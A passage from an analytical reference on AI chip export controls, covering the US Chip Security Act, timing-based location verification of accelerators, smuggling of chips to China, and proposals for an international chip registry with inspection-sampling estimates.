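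The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On that wording, a chip already in a foreign data center seems to be exempt until someone moves or resells it. The millions of chips sold since 2022 could stay outside the system for years.

The Senate included the Act and two other chip bills in its version of the annual defence bill. By early November the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final package, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. Her sources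 said the bills had changed very little. They still depend on both chambers passing the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster replied in November, telling MIT Technology Review that in private talks Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America says Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

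On the evidence so far, the association is right that the method is untested. The accuracy studies located ordinary computers in Europe and the United States, and nobody has published a large trial on AI chips in Malaysia or Vietnam. The claim of infeasibility is harder to defend, because the House text requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect and allows on-site audits, which companies already carry out. Nvidia has also since announced that it will require some customers to use its own location tool.

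Nvidia also argues that the problem is too small to need solving. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said authorities and the media had found an insignificant amount of diversion, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate, in which smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total. Nvidia also treats the diversion found so far as if it were all the diversion there is.

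### Backdoors and kill switches

China objects to tracking for a different reason. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. It pointed to calls in Washington for tracking features, and to claims by American experts that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and then campaigned publicly against adding them.

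CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (blocking the chip outside a permitted area). Companies may still be free to install kill switches.

The IAPS proposal would limit the risk of spying because regulators couldn't monitor chips without the owners' cooperation. Owners would only gain a way to prove roughly where their chips are. A timed reply contains nothing about the model the chip is running or the data it is processing. An owner could refuse to take part and keep a chip's location private, but the refusal would look suspicious.

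The fear of remote shutdown has more basis. Location checks alone can't switch a chip off, but later measures might, so a Chinese buyer could worry about shutdown without believing in a hidden backdoor. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify, as something regulators might use later. The second paper likewise suggests that chips could slow down or stop after failing a check, once tests had shown the system to be accurate and secure. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

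## Why might location verification fail against a state?

A commercial smuggler has to avoid notice only until the servers are delivered and paid for. A state with a secret program has to hide its chips for as long as it uses them, but it is much better equipped to do so. It may have laboratories that can take a chip apart, telecom companies that follow its orders, and years to work on the problem. It also keeps the chips in its own buildings, where no American inspector can see what its engineers do to them.

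IAPS sorts potential cheats by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. American technology companies would spend little and fear it greatly, so basic security is enough for them. Shell companies would spend more but still want to stay hidden. Rogue states would spend heavily and not care about discovery, and IAPS thinks only provably secure chips would hold up against them. A government cheating on an agreement would spend like a rogue state but fear discovery like a shell company. Its laboratories might be able to defeat a location check, but it might not try if a failed attempt could reveal the program.

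### A chip that never replies

The easiest way to escape a location check is to keep the chip offline, which takes no technical skill and doesn't slow its calculations. An accelerator needs only electricity and links to the other chips in its building. This weakens the comparison IAPS makes between location checks and the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones, because a phone loses most of its value without a network.

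The verifier can still question the owners of chips that don't respond, but many of their explanations would be true. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing checks can't start until someone has installed the chip and connected it, so they miss anything that happens during shipping and storage. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), many leading AI developers also want to disconnect their data centers from outside networks to protect their models. The CAIS Action Fund says that the Chip Security Act would protect such sites by allowing on-site audits instead.

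Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The repair trade's figures imply 20% to 50% a year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that a verifier would have to find out how many chips normally stop responding before treating any that do as suspicious.

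Waiting helps, because most legitimate chips eventually come back online and diverted ones don't. Suppose again that 3% of a million exported chips are offline for ordinary reasons at any time, and that these outages last 30 days on average and are equally likely to end on any day. The table shows how many legitimate chips would be overdue under different deadlines. The last column shows how many chips a front company the size of Company-1, buying 40,000 a year and diverting all of them, would obtain before its first chips missed the deadline.

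| Deadline after the last reply | Honest chips overdue | Chips the front obtains first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23,800 | 800 |
| 30 days | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| 90 days | 1,500 | 9,900 |
| 180 days | 70 | 19,700 |

A deadline of 90 days reduces the false alarms to a number that investigators might manage, but by then the front would have almost enough chips for a cluster of 10,000. Real outages would also be less evenly spread, because a delayed construction project can keep thousands of chips in boxes for months, and they would all become overdue at once.

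### What should follow a missed report?

The mildest response is to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests suit this because an owner can send in a chip that is switched off. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send specified chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner claimed that its silent chips were in storage but had sold half of them, the chance that it could return ten chosen at random would be about one in 1,000. If it had sold 5%, the chance would be about 60%, so detecting small diversions would need larger samples. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica.

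BIS or Nvidia could also suspend sales to an owner that can't explain why its chips aren't reporting their location. This would strongly deter a company that wants more chips next year, but it would do little to deter a front company that a state plans to use once and abandon. It wouldn't affect chips already delivered, and an honest company whose chips aren't reporting because its building is late would lose its place in the queue.

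The strongest response is to make the chip depend on regular approval. O'Gara and colleagues describe a digital licence that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work, after which it slows down or stops until the owner gets a new one. The chip needs a meter to count the work and a way to limit its speed. The issuer signs each licence so that owners can't forge one, numbers it so that they can't reuse it, and ties it to a single chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its products.

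Such a licence would penalize operators whose chips stopped responding, but it wouldn't show where the chips are. A front company in Malaysia could request licences for chips that were in China and forward the licences there. The issuer would therefore have to require a location check or an inspection before each renewal, and an honest data center that couldn't pass the timing test would then lose the use of its chips.

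Even rare renewal errors would cause problems, because each one could interrupt a training run. If every chip renewed monthly and one renewal in 1,000 failed, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten chips a month to these errors. By comparison, technicians would replace about four chips a month at the supercomputing center's rate.

| Response | What a dishonest owner loses | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on buyers' trust |
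|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation or return request | Its cover, if investigators get access | Staff time and a few chips in the post | Small |
| Suspended sales | Future deliveries | Delayed projects | Moderate |
| Renewable licences | The use of chips it already has | Working chips stop | Probably severe |

Buyers who distrust American chips can go elsewhere. In 2025, Transformer reported the argument that foreign governments might turn to Huawei if American chips came with tracking, though Huawei's products were then far behind. Huawei has since become China's leading source of AI computing power. Licences would worry buyers more than location checks do, because licences allow chips to be shut down remotely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that several parties could issue licences together. That would prevent Washington from acting alone, but depending on the voting rule, one hostile member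 might be able to block everyone's renewals.

When a chip stops reporting its location, the sensible first step is to investigate, and to suspend sales to owners who can't produce their chips. Requiring licences for chips to keep running would take longer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that making chips shut themselves down securely may require deeper changes than a location check does. Under the pending US bill, even an investigation might not follow. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. If a company could decide that a silent chip was not credible evidence, keeping chips offline would remain an easy way to avoid investigation.

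### Chips sold before the feature existed

The millions of A100s, H100s and H200s that Nvidia has already sold don't have to respond to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary timing check has worked on H100s, so a software update could probably add the feature to many of them. But owners would have to install the update, and anyone hiding a chip would refuse. The verifier would learn which owners had cooperated, but the remaining chips would include broken ones and second-hand ones whose owners nobody can name, as well as smuggled ones.

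O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour mechanisms that work on existing hardware, because the number of chips without them grows with every year of delay. If computing power doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, waiting one year makes this stock about 2.5 times as large. If growth then continued, the old chips would hold only about 16% of the world's computing power two years after all new chips began to include location verification. If an agreement froze growth, the old chips would stay important for as long as they lasted.

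### When the key no longer proves identity

If someone copied a chip's secret key into another device, that device could answer from the declared site while the chip worked somewhere else. The verifier would record a normal reply, whereas if the chip simply didn't reply, the verifier would at least know that something was missing.

Experts differ on how likely a state is to extract the cryptographic key from an Nvidia chip. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove because it is on the processor. Tee and Happel cite Nvidia's documentation to argue that the security system around the key isn't meant to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. Both can be right, because a national laboratory may routinely do things that a smuggler would find difficult. Most chip security, as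 O'Gara and colleagues point out, protects the owner from outsiders, but here the attacker owns the chip.

The effort per chip would still matter. If a team needed a full day for each chip, ten teams would take almost three years to copy the keys of 10,000 chips. A flaw that exposed the keys of a whole model at once would remove this obstacle. A state has no reason to copy keys while it can keep chips offline without consequences. Rules that penalise failure to report a chip's location would therefore push it towards a much harder method.

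One proposed remedy is a sealed enclosure that erases the key when it detects tampering. It would have to let out a lot of heat and would make repairs harder. False alerts could also disable working chips, which even at a low rate would be a nuisance in a cluster of thousands. Return requests help here too, since an owner can use a copied key to answer a server but can't send it to an embassy in place of a chip.

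### Fingerprints instead of keys

At a machine-learning workshop in 2026, Tee and Happel presented another remedy, which identifies a chip by small physical differences that arise in manufacturing. Unlike a stored key, these differences cannot be copied from the chip. The researchers' program makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint.

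Someone would run the program on each chip before sale and store the results. Later, a landmark server would ask the chip to run it again, compare the answer with the stored result and time the reply. Each request includes a number, called a seed, that changes the race, so an owner can't save one answer and reuse it after moving the chip.

The researchers tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs for each combination of chip and seed. They used two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks, and averaged over the possible splits. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

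Despite the perfect score, the sample was small enough that the 95% confidence interval for the paired runs goes down to 98.5%. At that accuracy, one round of checks on a million chips would produce 15,000 wrong results. Identifying one chip among 24 is also much easier than identifying one among a million, although a verifier would usually need only to confirm that a reply came from the expected chip. The test didn't cover ageing, transport or large changes in temperature, any of which might alter a fingerprint.

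The program's running time is a bigger problem. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds, while the delays that reveal distance last only a few milliseconds. An owner who found a way to finish 1% sooner would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 kilometres of fibre in each direction, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and say that ruling this out would require testers to try repeatedly to break the method. Their experiment measured only how well the method identifies a chip, so nobody yet knows how well it would locate one.

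Registration would also occupy each chip for about 12 hours before sale, since daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, each run eight times. That is tolerable for a product costing $30,000, but registration can't be done remotely for chips that smugglers already hold. A fingerprint also doesn't help with a chip that stays offline.

### When the timing itself is unreliable

AI Frontiers suggests that if replies were slowed so much that the chip could be almost anywhere, the delay would itself be a warning. O'Gara and colleagues say that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever its reply fails to rule that out.

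When IAPS applied the strictest distance limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, to real network timings, it concluded that the test would often fail for computers that really were nearby, perhaps more than half the time. A regulator that treated every failure as a sign that a chip had been moved would therefore suspect many honest owners, perhaps most of them. It would do better to look for changes in a chip's response times. IAPS suggests that a chip may have moved if its replies had been steady and then suddenly became slower or faster, though a change in the data center's internet connection would look the same.

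A looser limit on delay would fail fewer chips that are where their owners say they are, but an owner with a faster private connection could pass the check from somewhere else. A hostile government might also break into a landmark server, knock it offline, or get a telecom company to distort the measurements that the servers use to convert delay into distance.

The proposed defence is to use many well-protected servers and repeat the measurements, so that an attacker has to fool most of the servers consistently. Some methods still work when the attacker controls a share of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so adding servers is cheap. Extra servers would help less inside the suspected state, where its own telecom companies carry the traffic.

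### How much would it stop?

Location checks would hurt a smuggling ring most. With a 90-day deadline and an immediate stop to sales, a front like Company-1 would have obtained about 10,000 chips instead of roughly 80,000. More might get through if insiders worked to lift the stop, as two at Super Micro allegedly did. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argues that the checks would burden honest firms while sophisticated networks kept hiding their customers. The burden is real, but hiding the customer doesn't explain why thousands of chips have stopped responding. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that enforcement can't prevent all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large rings, which is what location checks do best.

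A state buying through intermediaries could get a few thousand chips from each front company and then abandon it. Or it could keep using the same fronts by diverting so few chips that the losses looked like normal outages. If 3% of chips normally failed to reply, a front could divert at most that share. Supplying 10,000 chips would then require fronts holding about 333,000, which would cost $10 billion at $30,000 each. The state could rent out the rest, but it would be running a cloud business with chip holdings more than twice Megaspeed's known imports. Its remaining option would be to forge replies in the laboratory, but a request to return the chips could expose that they were missing. Location checks would make the purchase slower and much more conspicuous, but not impossible.

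Location checks would do very little against a state that already has the chips. The state can keep undeclared chips offline, and there is no front company to question and perhaps no future sale to suspend. It could also move declared chips to a secret building nearby, since the timing check is too coarse to detect the move. Licences could stop its chips from working if the licensing feature was built in at the factory and the state's laboratories couldn't remove it. Licences would not affect chips that the state made itself, unless an agreement required them on those chips too.

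Evidence from outside the chips could fill part of this gap. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* raises the possibility of enforcing export controls by examining published models for traces of the hardware behind them, as DePue did. This works even if the chips never respond to a server, but a secret program could avoid it by not publishing its model. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each state's capabilities. For AI chips, the most useful such information would be a reliable record of how many the state had received.

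## What would a universal chip registry do that export controls cannot?

Under export controls, the US government learns who bought a chip, but it usually can't find out where the chip is a year later. A universal registry would record every AI chip from manufacture to destruction, and each member state would have to show where the chips on its territory are. A state that couldn't account for a chip would be in breach even if nobody had caught a smuggler. This duty would cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. No such registry exists, though researchers have published several designs since 2023.

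### What one government can enforce

US controls on AI chips depend mainly on the destination, so smugglers look for countries the controls don't cover. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips after Washington tightened its rules on China. Chinese companies rented computing power there, which seemed lawful at the time, and smugglers probably diverted some of the chips.

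BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, added licence requirements for those four countries and Brazil. A law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The Commerce Secretary can extend the list, but officials first have to notice a new route. India, through which C4ADS traced some shipments, is not among the five.

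The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent requires the shipments to be reported, monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) says the exemption is likely to favour American cloud companies over other data-center operators in Thailand.

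Smugglers could also use the exemption. Company-1 and Megaspeed would now need licences, but Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. A similar firm could claim to be building a data center in Malaysia, and its monthly reports would expose it only if someone checked them against the site.

BIS has little power over foreign resellers. It can fine them, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that arresting them takes an indictment and then extradition. The November rule puts more of the burden on sellers. Katten explains that if a data center refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. But a dishonest data center can still answer with false information.

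The bureau also had only about 240 enforcement staff in 2023 to cover all controlled goods. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, less than the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald think even that sum wouldn't fully make up for the bureau's lack of resources.

American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources. A tracker can show where a shipment went, which is valuable evidence in court. But officials have to suspect the shipment first, and smugglers who repack servers, as the logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did, may find the device.

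The biggest limit of export controls is that China has no duty to tell Washington how many accelerators it holds or to let anyone count them. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. These penalties may persuade Malaysia, but China has faced similar measures for years.

### How a registry would work

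The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. A milder agreement could use the same rules for chips:

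1. Manufacture: Monitors record new chips at the factory and follow them until someone installs them at a declared site. They watch the foundry, the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the plants that test, package and assemble the product. A plant that they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
2. Declaration: Within 120 days, each state lists its clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
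3. Transfer: A state gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, at home or abroad. The agreement's technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
4. Checks: Inspectors visit the sites and compare the chips with the list.
5. Destruction: A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that someone destroyed it under supervision. Nobody may sell its parts without permission.

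This would stop much of the untraced second-hand trade, but the draft is not quite a universal registry because it covers only clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. In computing power, two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, while a single B200 server, equivalent to about 20 H100s, is over it. Smaller holdings can stay outside the system as long as nobody combines them.

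Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but expect few loose ones to remain once states have listed their clusters. That may be too optimistic if a state is looking for loose chips. It could assemble 10,000 H100s from 625 lots of 16. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have no list showing that those chips were missing. Manufacturers already give accelerators serial numbers, so registering every chip at the factory seems better.

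Earlier proposals had different aims. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Software inside each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would later check a random sample of chips to see what they had trained. Without a record of chip ownership, a state could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes states declaring both their chips and the machines that make them. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage or destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them.

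Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build a registry on top of export controls. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. He compares this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that chips are easier to control at the source. The controlled nuclear goods he considers each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

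| Proposal | What goes on record | How inspectors check it | Why a state would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The owner of each data-center chip | Random chips, on site or at a neutral place | Assurance that rivals obey the same limits |
| Belfield | The identity and transfers of the most advanced chips | Random audits | Access to those chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100e and all newly made chips | Visits to declared sites and monitoring of factories | Fear of dangerous AI, access to AI infrastructure, and possible sanctions |

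Governments could instead try to find secret data centers directly. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with around 10,000 H100e, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several data centers. This could let a state divide its secret program among sites too small to find.

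### Counting the missing chips

A registry that covers both factories and owners allows a simple subtraction:

Chips missing = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100e make up roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a stock of about 20 million. Suppose factories had made that many, owners had registered 19.5 million, and inspectors had certified the destruction of 300,000. The remaining 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000 H100e each.

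The result is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors matter. Overestimating production by 1% could account for the whole gap of 200,000, while underestimating it by 1% would mean the true gap is twice as large.

Serial numbers would make the count much more useful than totals alone, because inspectors could list the missing chips and ask the last known owner of each one what happened to it. For new chips, the error in the count could be far below 1%, because the factory's record and the buyer's record should match chip by chip. For chips sold before the registry began, the last known owner would often be a reseller that had closed down or kept no records.

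A dishonest plant could also hide working chips by reporting them as defective. Huawei probably lost about a quarter of its Ascend 910Cs to defects. If a plant that started a million chips reported losses of 27% when the true figure was 25%, it could hide 20,000 working chips. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects too. They could also compare the plant's output with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, because every hidden accelerator would contain memory that some supplier had sold.

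### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

The subtraction can show that chips never reached the register, but not that someone moved them after registration. Inspectors would have to visit sites to detect that. They wouldn't need to check every chip, because they would soon find out from a random sample if many were missing.

If 5% of a site's registered chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that 60 chosen chips are all there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. Checking 60 therefore finds the gap about 95% of the time. The size of the site hardly matters, as long as it has many more than 60 chips. The general formula is:

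Checks needed = ln(1 − chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

| Share missing | Chips missing at a site with 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

Sampling also works across a whole country. If a state had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who checked 299 chips picked at random from the national list would probably find at least one missing. Shavit assumes that an inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place, so the 299 checks would take one person less than four months.

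Small gaps are hard to interpret because even honestly kept records contain mistakes. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong for innocent reasons, checking 2,995 chips will turn up about three discrepancies at a site where nothing is missing and about six at a site that has also lost 0.1% of its chips. Inspectors would need an explanation for each discrepancy before they could tell record-keeping errors from theft.

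Shavit's own plan needs many more inspections because he is looking for evidence of a particular training run, which might involve very few chips. At the speed he assumes for future hardware, about 100 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a year. He estimates that inspectors would need to make 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run among 10 million chips within 30 days of its end. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

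Larger runs are easier to detect. If a state with 100,000 H100s spent a year on a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, the run would use about 4,000 of those chips, and inspectors would need to check only about 60 chips a year to detect it.

### Return requests and inspection fraud

BIS would need a registry to make short-notice return requests, because it can't ask for a particular chip without knowing who has it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending owners replacement chips while inspectors examine the originals. BIS could also require owners to use an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere else.

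Return requests would work less well against a state cheating on an agreement. Under export controls, returning a chip by the short deadline shows that it was still in the permitted country. But a government hiding registered chips at home could take the requested ones out of its secret data center and deliver them on time. The requests would still expose chips that someone had sold abroad or lost.

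Inspectors would therefore have to go to the declared site and choose the serial numbers after arriving. If they announced the numbers beforehand, the owner would need to bring back only 60 chips. Scher and colleagues suggest teams should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Moving 10,000 chips in that time would be difficult, because their servers weigh about 154 tonnes, but a state might manage a few hundred. Permanent cameras could record such deliveries. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material between visits.

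A chip's label isn't enough to identify it, as the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers for a quick first check, then switching on the chip and confirming its identity with the secret key stored inside. Inspectors would have to rely more on physical examination for A100s, which have weaker support for the key check.

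A state with many data centers could also gamble that inspectors would not visit the ones with missing chips. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year. If a country had 200 declared data centers and inspectors chose 18 at random, a single site with missing chips would have a 9% chance of a visit. The MIRI draft would address this by moving smaller clusters into fewer, larger facilities, where owners could still use their chips remotely. It would also help if inspectors sampled chips from the national list and visited the sites where those chips were recorded.

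### Objections

Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to account for. Shavit accepts that governments may never find some of them, and that a training run small enough to use only those chips would escape detection. He expects the problem to shrink as newer hardware overtakes them. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. They are right in the case of an agreement that freezes computing power. They would use sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with data-center technicians to find old chips, and they think consolidating most of them is feasible.

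A universal registry would require China to declare chips that were smuggled in violation of US export controls. If the United States used those declarations to prosecute dealers or demand the hardware back, owners would have good reason to hide their chips. An amnesty for chips declared by the deadline would reward past smuggling, but without one the registry would start out missing many chips.

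A state could also use the 120 days before the first declarations to move chips to a secret site, before anyone had a list to compare them with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged introduction, starting with the largest data centers, could give states more time to hide chips.

Outside records can't account for the chips a member state makes in its own factories. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could report what they shipped to China, but not what Chinese companies made. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. This is only a rough limit. If China made 250,000 H100e a year, as IFP's estimate implies, and the inspectors' count was 10% too low, the state could hide 25,000 a year. Full-time monitors inside the factory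 would be more accurate, but the government would have to admit them.

Companies and militaries would object to revealing where their chips are, because a full register would show competitors each company's capacity and foreign armed forces which buildings to attack. Scher and colleagues count the second effect as a benefit, since it would be easier to disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement, but a government asked to sign might disagree.

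Some safeguards could limit what inspectors see. Shavit proposes letting owners remove sensitive parts such as storage and send the chips to a neutral inspection site, so that inspectors needn't enter the data center. States could also submit encrypted lists and unlock only the entries that inspectors sampled. The national totals would have to remain visible, or nobody could do the subtraction.

Countries that refused to join could receive diverted chips or host a secret data center. Under the MIRI draft, members would keep export controls on them and could add sanctions. Taiwan needs special treatment because TSMC is there and many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States that might serve as a model.

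China seems to have little reason to join now. Belfield relies on the offer of advanced chips as an incentive, which would attract a country with no chip industry. But Beijing kept H200s out for months after Washington approved their sale, and Huawei is already China's leading source of AI computing power. The offer would be more attractive if Chinese companies remained short of chips, as they seem to have been in late 2026.

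Reciprocity may be a better incentive. Shavit notes that Russia let Americans inspect its missiles because it gained certainty about American ones. China might similarly accept inspectors if it could send its own to Google's and Microsoft's data centers, but the United States would have to let them in, which might be just as hard to negotiate. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues go further and would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10^22 operations. They acknowledge that there isn't yet the political will for their agreement.

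The proposal may also leave a loophole in enforcement. Its Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspicious sites, and its proactive decisions would need consensus. If that requirement applied to these inspections, either country could block one on its own territory.

### The case for acting alone

Washington can change its export rules without other countries' agreement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed its latest rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, although public comments are open until 19 January 2027. In Shenzhen, prices rose and dealers ran out of B300s, which suggests that such measures can have a quick effect, though it's too early to know how long it will last. An agreement with China could take years to negotiate, and traders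 could keep smuggling in the meantime.

Scher and Thiergart accept that cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very good protection of model weights preserved the American lead. The US government could then regulate the leading developers itself. But that strategy would work only if few chips leaked, few weights were stolen and Chinese chip production stayed weak. The smuggling estimates cast doubt on the first condition, and Huawei's growth casts doubt on the third.

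Acting quickly also creates uncertainty for foreign companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls. But according to National Law Review, BIS now claims that renting it to Chinese companies from data centers abroad has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

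Governments could start a registry before any agreement. BIS could record who owns each exported chip, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, and require buyers to report what they have in stock. Covering resales abroad would need help from foreign companies and governments, which might not always give it. The Data Center Validated End User program, for preapproved foreign data centers, required its members to keep inventory logs and report twice a year until the November rule abolished it along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

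## How much could a state obtain under each regime?

If smuggling into China had continued at its 2025 pace, the country could have held about 1.9 million H100e of chips that no inspector had counted after three more years. With a universal registry and inspections, the figure would be about 420,000, two-thirds of it chips already in the country when the registry began. Both numbers are illustrative and come from this reference's own model, which is simple enough to check by hand. Some of its inputs are published estimates and others are guesses. China is the example because all the published smuggling estimates concern China.

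### The calculation

The model is one line:

Secret stock = old chips that stay hidden + new chips that arrive each year − chips that fail

Here, an "old" chip is one that reached the country before the agreement began, whatever its age, and a "secret" chip is one that inspectors have no record of. The government need not hold the secret chips, and many would probably be in companies' data centers, running AI models for customers.

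Suppose an agreement had begun at the end of 2025, when China held about 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips by Epoch AI's median estimate. If owners left half of them out of the declarations, the secret stock would start at 330,000 H100e. The median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e. If the agreement cut that flow by 90%, 48,000 H100e would still arrive each year, or 144,000 in three years. The secret stock would then total 474,000 H100e, before subtracting any chips that had failed.

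If 5% of the stock fails for good each year, and new chips start to fail in the year after they arrive, the stock would be about 362,000 chips after one year, 391,000 after two and 420,000 after three.

Old chips make up 70% of the total before failures. At 48,000 H100e a year, new arrivals would take almost seven years to match them. Cutting the hidden share from 50% to 40% would remove 66,000 H100e, almost as much as halving the inflow for all three years (72,000 H100e).

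### Evidence for the inputs

Epoch AI's 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for the starting stock and 189,000 to 1.29 million for smuggling in 2025. Using 2025 as the normal year makes the results larger. The median estimate for smuggling in 2024 was only 159,000, and the average for the two years is about 320,000. Part of the increase came from changes in US rules that gave buyers more reason to smuggle, and the disruption of several large schemes may since have reduced the flow.

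The starting stock leaves out chips that China obtained lawfully, although a government could hide those too. ChinaTalk estimates the stock inside China by source:

| Source | H100e | Who outside China has a record |
|---|---|---|
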